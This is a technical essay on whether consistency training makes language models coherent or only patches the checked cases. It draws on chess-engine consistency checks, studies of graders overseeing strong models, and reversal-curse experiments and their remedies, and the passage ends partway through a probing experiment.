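# Does consistency training make a model coherent, or only fix the cases that were checked?

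## Checking answers against each other when nobody knows the right ones

Consistency training is any training that rewards a model for giving consistent answers, either across related inputs or across repeated samples on the same input. Developers usually train and test a model against correct answers, called labels, which people supply. Where labels cost too much, researchers have long used agreement among the model's own outputs as a substitute. Consistency training now also attracts interest because there are some questions for which nobody can supply a label.

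When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and train the model until they are. People disagree about whether this training makes the model coherent, meaning that its answers also agree on related questions it wasn't trained on, or only removes contradictions in the cases somebody checked. Doubt about coherence comes largely from the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that ask for A given B. The failure persists even in models that have seen many other facts in both directions.

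### When the graders run out

A superhuman model answers questions in some domain better than the people who would have to grade it. Chess engines, which score positions and choose moves, are the standard example. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty this creates, which software testers call the oracle problem. A tester finds faults by comparing a program's output with the expected output, but no chess player can say what score a hard position deserves.

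Outside games, people can still grade most answers, but doing so is getting harder. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-mark questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to faulty questions, answer keys or grading software, and four to the model. On a harder set of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists discarded the flawed items, leaving 116 of the original 202. Specialists could still settle who was right, but they had to review each problem carefully.

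Less specialized graders have a harder time. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three raters were 62.5% accurate, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The important cases for oversight are the ones the model gets wrong, and the committees answered only 36.7% of those correctly. When raters first saw a list of the model's candidate answers with reasons, that figure fell to 20.6%. The study deliberately used tasks that are difficult for models, so people would have even fewer errors to catch on easier tasks.

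### Rules that the true answers must obey

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other instead of whether each one is correct. Someone who does not know the right answers to two questions may still know how those answers must relate. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team cannot win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, however Argentina performs.

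Formally, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the true answers, which exist but which nobody knows. A consistency rule has the form

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n),$$

where $P$ is a relation between the questions that a person can verify and $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. A model $f$ is consistent with the rule if $Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$ holds for all inputs that satisfy $P$. A consistency check looks for inputs where it does not.

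The simplest rules require a model to give the same answer twice, as with two wordings of one question. Less direct rules require that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one, or that forecasts of the men's 100-meter world record not get slower in later years. Similarly, a model that denies a defendant bail should not grant it if the same defendant had committed more crimes. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 defendants.

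If the inputs satisfy $P$, the true answers satisfy $Q$. So if the model's answers to those inputs do not satisfy $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, though the violation does not show which. This inference works only if the rule is sound. If a careless paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, the model can answer both versions correctly and still violate the rule.

Passing a consistency check makes an answer more likely to be right but doesn't prove that it is. An engine that scored every chess position as a draw would pass any check based on rotating the board. Real models can also be consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put 800 finance questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, varying the wording, the order of the options and other features of each question. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants,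 and in most of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Still, by the paper's counts, highly consistent answers were wrong only about 6% of the time, compared with about 34% for answers with low consistency.

### Mirrored boards and a superhuman engine

Chess suits the framework because its symmetries are obvious to a beginner while its positions defeat grandmasters. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They applied four checks:

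- *Board transformations.* Without pawns or castling rights, a board has no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting it should leave the evaluation unchanged. Each synthetic position went through seven such transformations, and the largest difference counted.
- *Position mirroring.* White receives Black's setup and Black receives White's. This works for any position.
- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not alter the expected result.
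- *Recommended moves.* Playing the move that the engine itself rates best should barely change its evaluation.

The last three checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table shows the share of positions where two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
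| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Severe failures are rare, occurring on 0.02% of 200,000 boards, or about 40 boards. In one such failure, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, then at zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

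Random sampling understates how many such positions can be found. The same researchers ran a genetic algorithm against a stronger setting of the engine. It started from 1,000 random boards, kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, swapped and moved pieces among them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting over. Over 50,000 boards, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.01% for random search. Two further runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. It found small differences less often than random search did, so its advantage was in finding severe cases. A measured failure rate therefore depends on both the model and how the questions are chosen.

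How much these violations matter is debatable. Martin and colleagues repeated an earlier study on Stockfish, another leading engine, and at first confirmed its findings. That study had let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead. When Martin and colleagues used deeper searches and positions from real games, the discrepancies became much rarer, and for any given position they disappeared beyond some depth. The cause was mostly the order in which the program examines legal moves, which Martin and colleagues consider a feature of the search, not a bug. The check is still valid, since one of two conflicting scores at the shallow depth is wrong, but the result shows that a true violation can be of little use to anyone trying to improve the program. More search also helped Leela, but slowly. Searching eight times as much cut the failures on recommended moves by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

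Language models break the same rules far more often. Hu, Cao and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and their half-turn rotations. Even the best model scored the two positions within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs.

### The same check as a training signal

A check that serves as a test leaves the model as it was. To train on the check, a developer turns the size of each violation into a penalty and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so as to shrink that penalty. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, and Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, both give general formulas for this. Combined and written as a quantity to minimize, they come to

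$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x_1, x_2) \sim T}\big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x_1), f_\theta(x_2)\big) \big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which penalizes departures from known answers. The second term is the consistency loss. $T$ is the set of related pairs the developer chose, $d$ measures how badly two outputs violate the rule and is zero when they satisfy it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency loss relative to the ordinary loss. For a rotated chess board, $d$ could be $|f_\theta(x_1) - f_\theta(x_2)|$. For a yes-or-no question and its negation, it could be $|f_\theta(x_1) + f_\theta(x_2) - 1|$. Some developers sample several answers, keep those that agree, and train the model to reproduce them instead of computing such a penalty. Africa and Mani also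 count this as consistency training.

The ordinary loss stays in the formula because a model can satisfy many consistency rules by giving one answer to everything. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images was trained only on agreement between paraphrases, and it was answering "Yes" to every question before the end of its first pass through the data. With an accuracy term added, its accuracy stayed above 80% while its answers to paraphrases became more similar. Some methods use consistency as the only supervision, so they need another way to keep the model from giving the same answer to everything.

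The consistency loss averages only over the pairs in $T$, so any effect on other pairs is a side effect. Training may well make those pairs more consistent too, because the same parameters produce all of the model's answers and a change made for one pair alters others. Pres and colleagues hope it will. They compare consistency training with instruction tuning, in which a model trained on some formats of instruction learns to follow others, and suggest that a model might likewise come to respect consistency relations in general. They report no experiment that tests this.

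### Patching

The pessimistic alternative is patching, in which training removes the inconsistencies that somebody checked but leaves untested ones of the same kind. A hypothetical count shows why patching is easy to miss.

Suppose a model answers 3,000 of 10,000 pairs of related questions inconsistently. A developer draws 1,000 pairs at random, finds about 300 inconsistent ones, and trains the model until it answers them all consistently. The measured rate of inconsistency on those 1,000 pairs falls from about 30% to 0. If the training changed nothing else, about 2,700 inconsistent pairs remain, and the rate across all 10,000 has fallen only from 30% to about 27%.

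The developer could find this out by testing the model on a fresh 1,000 of the 9,000 held-out pairs, which were kept out of training so that they could serve as a test. The fault rate would still be 30% if training had fixed only the pairs it used, and 0 if it had made the model fully coherent. A rate of 15% would mean that training had also removed half of the faults in the pairs it didn't use.

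Testing on new random pairs can show whether training fixed more than the checked cases only when faults are common. If a model broke a rule on 0.02% of pairs, the rate of Leela's severe failures on transformed boards, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain no violations about four times in five, even if training had fixed nothing. A developer would need a far larger sample, or an adversarial search repeated after training.

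### Four levels of improvement

Transfer is improvement on cases left out of training, and "left out" can mean several things. For example, a developer might train a forecaster to give a question and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. One of the training pairs could be about whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035.

*New wordings of trained cases* are the test closest to training. The developer asks about the same Senate seats in different words. A model that fails has learned the correction only for particular wordings.

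A harder test uses *new facts under the same rule*. The pair is now about banana exports, which never came up in training, but the rule about negation is the same. The fresh 1,000 pairs in the invented count would expose patching at this level. A careful design separates new facts from new wording. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), a study of how models learn new facts, uses four templates for its training sentences and holds out a fifth, along with some of the subjects. A model might learn to link Paris with the word "crab" and then be asked about Munich in the fifth template. Asking about Paris in that template would test only new wording.

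Training a forecaster on negation might also help with *different rules*. It might make the forecaster agree with itself across paraphrases, or make its conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule, the formula that ties the probability of A given B to that of B given A. As an easier substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to about five test cases, too few to establish harm, but the results show no sign of improvement on those two rules either.

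Accuracy is separate from consistency. A model that always gave the true answer would pass every sound check, because true answers obey the rules. But a model can pass every check and still be wrong, and training for agreement can even make its answers less accurate. If a forecaster gives 90% to one wording of a question and 50% to another, the consistency loss is equally low whether both become 90% or both become 50%. Researchers need labels to tell which outcome is more accurate, so they can measure accuracy only on questions that somebody can still grade.

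## Facts learned in one direction: adding reversed examples does not help the others

Reversal curse experiments test whether training a language model on some facts in both directions helps it reverse other facts that it learned in only one direction.

### Thirty facts in both orders

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name. They wanted facts that no model could have met before, so they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, which they paired at random. In one pair, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They split the facts into three groups of 30:

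- *Name first.* Every training sentence puts the name before the description.
- *Description first.* Every training sentence puts the description before the name.
- *Both orders.* Half of the sentences about each person put the name first, and half put the description first.

Each fact in the first two groups came in 30 paraphrases, and each fact in the third came in 60, for 3,600 sentences in all. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the existing model further) on the whole set, then asked it about the first two groups in wordings it hadn't seen.

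The 30 people in the both-orders group were included to give the model a chance to learn that a sentence in one order makes the reversed sentence likely too. They never appeared in the test, and the model did not apply the pattern to the other 60 people. In the trained direction, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) gave the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts and the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts. In the reverse direction, it scored 0.0% on the name-first facts and 0.1% on the description-first facts. The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a long description word for word.

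A model that scored zero could still have learned something, if the right name had become more likely without becoming the top answer. To test this, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description from the name-first group and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference across 12 training runs on four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was slightly more likely on average.

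Thirty facts shown in both directions may be too few to teach a rule, so a larger experiment used 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases of each, about 40,000 sentences in total. The model still scored 0.0% when tested in reverse on both groups of facts shown in only one direction. This was a single run of the smallest GPT-3 model, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Berglund and colleagues ran another experiment with far more demonstrations. The training data contained instructions to give specific answers to specific questions, such as "Charlotte's Web" when asked about a favorite childhood book. One version of the data put the question first in each instruction, and the other put the answer first. There were 1,100 question-answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them the data also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. The researchers tested Meta's open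 Llama-1 models on the remaining 100 pairs. The models scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first but below 7% when they had put the answer first, so the 1,000 examples of reversing answer-first instructions had not helped with the other 100.

They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because outsiders don't know which order GPT-4's training text used. We also can't infer much about current models from it, since their training text may cover more of these facts in both directions.

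### Larger versions of the test

The main result has held up in a newer model than GPT-3 and Llama-1. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, again including a group of people described in both orders. They tested whether the model preferred the right name to three wrong ones. For people described in only one order, it almost never did, which is worse than guessing. The model preferred names that had followed a description during training, and only the people described in both orders had such names. The extra facts had taught it to answer with those names, which were wrong for everyone else.

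Other researchers have trained models from scratch on far more facts stated in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) paired 10,000 code names with 10,000 others. They trained a small model on every pair forwards and half of the pairs backwards, then tested it on the other half backwards. They also trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and reversed questions about half of them, then tested it on reversed questions about the rest. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained on every fact in both directions for 50,000 entities and six kinds of relation.

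| Experiment | Trained in both directions | Accuracy on other facts in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, GPT-3 | 30 people | 0.0–0.1% |
| Celebrities, larger set | 100 people | 0.0% |
| Instructions, Llama-1 | 1,000 question-answer pairs | under 7% |
| Code names | 5,000 pairs | 0.0% |
| Biographies, full name | 50,000 people | 0.0% |
| Six relations | 50,000 entities | 0.0% |

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) uses the same design, training on most facts in both directions and testing the reverse of a held-out subset.

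However, Lampinen and colleagues also built a web of invented categories and properties, and there fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals. They suggest that other training sentences gave the model another way to infer the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might work out that eagles are birds if it has also been trained on "eagles have wings".

### Why the reverse probability does not move

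Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Training on "A is B" minimizes $-\log p(B \mid A)$, which raises the probability of B after A. The probability of A after B, $p(A \mid B)$, doesn't appear in that loss. Masked training, in which a model fills in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, sometimes hides A and so trains the model to predict A from B.

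In a coherent model the two probabilities would be linked by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names and one description B. After training, the model gives B a probability of 0.9 following the right name and 0.0001 following each of the other 999. The probability of the right name given B should then be

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 999 \times 0.0001 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90.$$

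A model with the reversal curse gives the right name a probability of about 0.001, no higher than any other name. The model's own forward probabilities imply that this should be 0.90, so a consistency check could find the gap without labels.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied a model simple enough to show why training leaves the gap open. In its simplest form, the model is a grid of numbers $\Theta$, in which the entry in row A and column B sets how strongly A predicts B. A training step on "A, then B" changes the entries in row A in proportion to

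$$\Delta\Theta_{A,k} \propto \mathbf{1}[k = B] - p(k \mid A),$$

where $k$ runs over all the words and $\mathbf{1}[k = B]$ is 1 for the word B and 0 for the others. The step raises the entry for B, lowers the rest of row A, and changes no other row. But predicting A from B depends on row B. Training on other pairs in both directions changes only the rows that belong to those pairs.

Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version for words represented by long random vectors, where the rows overlap slightly. Every pair but one appears in both directions in training. Training can make the ordinary loss arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing reversal stays high. The proof shows how this failure can arise, but it doesn't establish that large language models must fail this way, because they share parameters among facts much more than this toy model does.

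Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gave a similar explanation, which a reader quoted under the post where Berglund and colleagues announced their results. In Nanda's account, the model stores the fact in something like a look-up table, and training on "A is B" creates an entry that leads from A to B but not the separate entry that would lead from B to A.

### Reversing a fact in the prompt

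The same models can reverse a fact in their prompt, though they don't apply the same rule to facts stored in their parameters. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three solved examples and then a statement in one order, and asked for it in the other. Every size of the model scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.7% in one. Lampinen and colleagues put the entire celebrity training set into Gemini's prompt, and the model then reversed nearly all of the facts that it could not reverse after fine-tuning.

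Multiple-choice questions fall between these cases, because the model must recall the fact but can see the possible answers. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on the name-first and description-first celebrities. When asked who fitted a description from the name-first group, the models almost never produced the right name. When given four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

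The description-first group gave the opposite result. The models could usually produce the name unaided, but when offered four names they did little or no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models search for facts. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name, whichever order the training sentences had used. This works for name-first facts, because the model can recall each name's description and compare it with the question, but it fails for description-first facts, because the model can't recall the description from the name.

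Choosing among four names in this way is the Bayes calculation with four candidates instead of 1,000. It needs only forward probabilities, so success on multiple-choice questions shows that the reverse answer can be worked out from what the model has stored, but not that the model has stored the reverse. Because the answer can be worked out, reasoning before answering might also help.

Lin and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness with more training. They added a second group of celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about them. The models improved on new questions about the second group but stayed near chance on the original one. Adding examples with written-out reasoning didn't change this.

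### Repair by coverage

Golovneva and colleagues proposed reverse training, which gives the model every training text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. In the reversed copy, the model has to predict A after seeing B. Reversing word by word garbles names, turning Mary Lee Pfeiffer into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they also tried two other versions. One keeps each name intact. The other cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks, but not the words inside them.

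Both gentler versions raised accuracy on the code names from 0% to 100%, although the random-chunk version did so only when chunks could be as long as a name. On invented celebrities, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters was trained with random chunks of up to 25 tokens (words or pieces of words). When tested in reverse, its accuracy rose from 0.0% to 99.0% on name-first facts and from 4.0% to 70.0% on description-first facts. Keeping only names intact gave 89.7% on name-first facts but 6.0% on description-first facts, because that method still scrambles the descriptions.

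Reverse training only slightly reduced the model's other abilities. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch with random-chunk reversal, averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation.

The method works by adding the missing direction for each fact. One of its failures shows how narrow the effect is. In the biographies, the name comes first, so in the reversed copy it comes after all the other details. Models trained this way could name almost everyone when the question listed all six details, but almost nobody when it gave only a birth date. They had learned to predict the name from all the details together, as in the reversed text, but not from one detail alone.

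Training on reversed text also did not enable a model to reverse new facts it later learned from ordinary sentences. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens of text both forwards and in reverse, then fine-tuned it on ordinary sentences about the invented celebrities. It scored 0.0% and 0.3% on reversals of those facts.

Whether adding reversed text counts as a solution depends on the aim. One commenter on Berglund and colleagues' post expected it to work but thought it avoided the interesting question of why training on "A is B" doesn't generalize. A developer who has all the facts as text may not care about that question. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. With these added, fine-tuning on the celebrity facts worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. Nobody had to write the reversals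 by hand, but the model still had to write them for each sentence.

Training can cover the reverse direction without stating the fact in reverse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model the husbands of 100 invented wives, then asked it to name each husband's wife. With each fact, they included two statements that add no information, such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy in reverse rose from about 0% to about 50%, although no training sentence stated that Bob's wife is Alice.

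This contradicts the then-common view that an autoregressive model must be trained on each fact in reverse. But the effect is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long, and the plainer statement "the name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Ma and colleagues also added these statements for every couple they tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding them for some couples would help with others.

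### Added data is not a consistency loss

Reverse training and the both-orders groups add data. They do not use a loss that compares two of the model's outputs. When the training text contains a fact in both directions, the loss for that fact is

$$-\log p(B \mid A) - \log p(A \mid B),$$

and each term compares one output with an answer in the text. A consistency loss would instead penalize the difference between the model's reverse probability and the one that its forward probabilities imply. In the example with 1,000 names, that is the difference between 0.001 and 0.90. No sentence would have to state the fact in reverse.

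But the model could also remove that difference by forgetting the fact. If the description became as unlikely after the right name as after the others, Bayes' rule would imply a reverse probability of 0.001, which the model already gives. So training needs the ordinary loss here too.

The rule for reversing facts must also be sound. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid reversal of "A is B", and that each relation needs its proper inverse, such as "child of" for "parent of". Zhu and colleagues mention a symmetric loss as a possible remedy, which they did not test, but warn that a model trained with it on "John is tall" might learn to produce "tall is John".

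No published experiment appears to have applied a symmetry loss to some stored facts and then tested whether the model could reverse others, so the reversal curse provides only indirect evidence. A model can be trained on thousands of facts in both directions without learning to reverse the rest. A consistency loss that only brought the trained facts to the same state might do no better, but it would change the parameters differently, so the result could also differ.

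Two studies come close. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) trained a model to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with its subject and object swapped. With as few as 48 training examples, the model scored 100% on test sentences, even when code numbers replaced the names. However, the input contains both sentences, so the task does not require recall, much like giving GPT-3 a fact in its prompt.

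In their work on stored facts, Wang and Sun first replaced each entity's two-token name with a single symbol. Standard models then learned to reverse held-out facts without special training. With 50,000 entities in both directions, the models scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. So neither the architecture nor ordinary next-word training rules out learning the rule from examples. Wang and Sun suspect that when names have several tokens, a model represents a person one way when it reads the name and another way when it predicts it, so facts learned in one role don't connect to the other.

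Wang and Sun therefore trained models to predict an internal representation of the answer instead of its words. The loss was lower when the prediction matched the model's own representation of the right name and differed from its representations of other names. These models reversed many facts that appeared in only one direction in training, where standard models scored 0.0%. The loss compares two of the model's own internal states, but it still needs labels, which come from the right names in the training text. Wang and Sun also had to specify where in the network the representations sit. The gains shrank in deeper models, and when 20 entities shared each first or last name, accuracy in some of those models fell almost to zero.

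## Training objectives that repair reversal but seem to store each fact twice

Changing the training objective can repair reversal without adding reversed sentences to the data. The objective determines which words a model must predict and which words it can see while predicting them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry confirmed that two masked objectives work where ordinary training fails. When they looked inside the models, they found signs that each fact was stored as two separate entries rather than one that could be read in either direction.

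### One fact under three objectives

The reverse of the invented fact "dax are fiercer than fep" is "fep are meeker than dax". Coda-Forno and colleagues call dax the source and fep the target in both sentences. In their simplest dataset, each fact has only three tokens, written here as "dax fiercer fep". The table shows one training example under each objective.

| Objective | What the model reads | What it must predict |
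|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | dax fiercer fep, one word at a time | "fiercer" after "dax", then "fep" after "dax fiercer" |
| Masked language modeling | (blank) fiercer fep | "dax", from the words around the blank |
| Masked fine-tuning | (blank) fiercer fep, a separator, then dax fiercer fep | each word of the full copy, starting with "dax" |

In other training examples the blank covers the relation or the target. Masked language modeling needs a network that can look at words on both sides of the blank, such as Google's BERT. Most current language models look only backwards. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, designed masked fine-tuning for these models. The model still predicts from left to right, but it first reads a copy of the text with gaps. If $x$ is the full text and $\tilde{x}$ the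 copy with gaps, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}, x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the part of the full copy before word $i$. When the gap hides the source, the first term is the loss for predicting "dax" after reading "(blank) fiercer fep". The model therefore practices naming dax given fep, although the data contain only the forward sentence.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, had already traced the reversal curse to the choice of prediction targets. They tested this with made-up keys and values. A model trained to predict the next token scored 100% at giving the value for a key and 0% at giving the key for a value. Training with a fixed share of the tokens masked gave scores of 21% and 22%, while varying that share at random from 0 to 100% gave 100% in both directions. They explain that a low fixed share may never hide the whole of a name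 that spans several tokens, so the visible part gives away the rest.

### Two hundred facts held out in one direction

The simplest dataset, Simple Reversal, comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse, such as "fiercer" and "meeker". That makes 20,000 facts, or 40,000 sequences counting both directions. The training data contain every forward sequence and 19,800 of the reversed ones. The other 200 are the test.

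These data include 99% of the facts in both directions, and one training example in eight puts a fact and its reverse side by side. Lampinen and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on them from scratch with next-token prediction. The model recalled the 200 facts whose reversals were held out, and it could reverse a fact placed in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the held-out reversals.

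Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated this experiment with the masked objectives, then fine-tuned pretrained models on other datasets, including one of 100 comparisons between nonsense words and one of the fictional celebrities from the original reversal experiments. The last column below gives the result when training never hid the source.

| Dataset | Next-token prediction | Masked language modeling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
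|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Masked training again did better than next-token training on a fourth dataset, a hierarchy of invented categories. The paper plots this result but doesn't give the numbers.

The gap between the two masked objectives on the nonsense and celebrity data is hard to interpret because the models also differed. Masked language modeling used a BERT model with 340 million parameters, and masked fine-tuning used Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Pan and colleagues got better results from masked fine-tuning on the celebrity data. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the reverse score rose from 0.0% to 94.9% on name-first facts and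 from 2.7% to 92.3% on description-first facts. Three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters improved by similar amounts. On questions about 94 Wikipedia articles on events of 2025, the Llama model's reverse score rose from 28.2% to 93.0%.

None of the celebrities in the data Pan and colleagues used appeared in both orders, so masked fine-tuning didn't need examples of other facts in both directions. Such examples had helped next-token training very little.

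Masked training doesn't fully fix the reversal curse. He, Wei and colleagues found in *DiffER* that diffusion language models, which write text by filling in blanks, also have it. One cause they identify is that training breaks up entity names.

### The source has to be a prediction target

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient, to find out which part of masked training repairs reversal. They still hid the relation and the target but never the source, and reversal fell to 0% on all three datasets in the table. Under masked fine-tuning, the model still had to write "dax" in the full copy, but it could read the word in the copy with gaps. To learn the reversal, it had to produce the source without seeing it.

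The 200 facts were therefore less fully held out than the design suggests. Their reversed sentences never appeared in training, but the masked objectives made the model predict the source from the target for each fact. This resembles reverse augmentation, except that the missing direction comes from the objective instead of extra text. Someone who saw only the training sentences would mistake the result for transfer to new facts.

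Some transfer did occur. In training, the model filled the gap in "(blank) fiercer fep", while in the test it had to complete "fep meeker", which uses a different relation word and a different order. The model had to learn that these two questions have the same answer. It never answered "dax" when Coda-Forno and colleagues gave it "fep fiercer", which "dax" would complete falsely, so it had not merely linked the two names. They accept that, judged by behavior alone, this could be called latent generalization. Among the levels of transfer, though, it is closer to handling a new wording of a trained fact than to reversing a new fact.

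The paper doesn't specify whether the ablation also kept the source visible in the reversed sentences of the other 19,800 facts. If so, it removed the model's examples of reversal as well as its practice on the test facts. Next-token training is a cleaner comparison because it kept those examples and still scored close to zero.

Every variant of masked fine-tuning that sometimes hid the source produced some correct reversals. Hiding the source alone did not reliably work with masked language modeling, which required hiding the target as well.

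Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a model with masked language modeling on forward sentences but never hid the target. When asked to complete "dax fiercer", the model scored 0%, although "fep" had been visible every time it trained on the forward sentence. This failure mirrors the reversal curse, since practice at predicting dax from fep did not teach the model to predict fep from dax. It is also evidence that the model learns the two directions separately, and this evidence doesn't depend on interpreting the model's internal states.

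### Looking for one entry or two

A model could answer in both directions from one stored fact, or it could store "dax leads to fep" and "fep leads to dax" separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a shared fact in the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They recorded these states when the model was about to supply the missing name, in the parts of each layer that earlier research had described as a kind of memory.

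One test measured how far apart the states were. The cosine distance between two states $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For 20 facts, the researchers compared the forward state with the state for the reverse, and with the states for other facts. Some of those facts shared the source, some shared the relation, and some shared neither. Under both masked objectives, the reverse was far from the forward fact. Under masked language modeling, it was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

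Two distant states might still be connected by a regular rule. In some models of word meaning, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If reversal worked like that, subtracting the state for a reversed fact from the state for the forward fact would give a recognizable difference. The researchers computed

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = \text{fact}_1 - \text{reverse of fact}_1, \qquad \Delta_2 = \text{fact}_1 - \text{fact}_2,$$

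and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would be right half the time.

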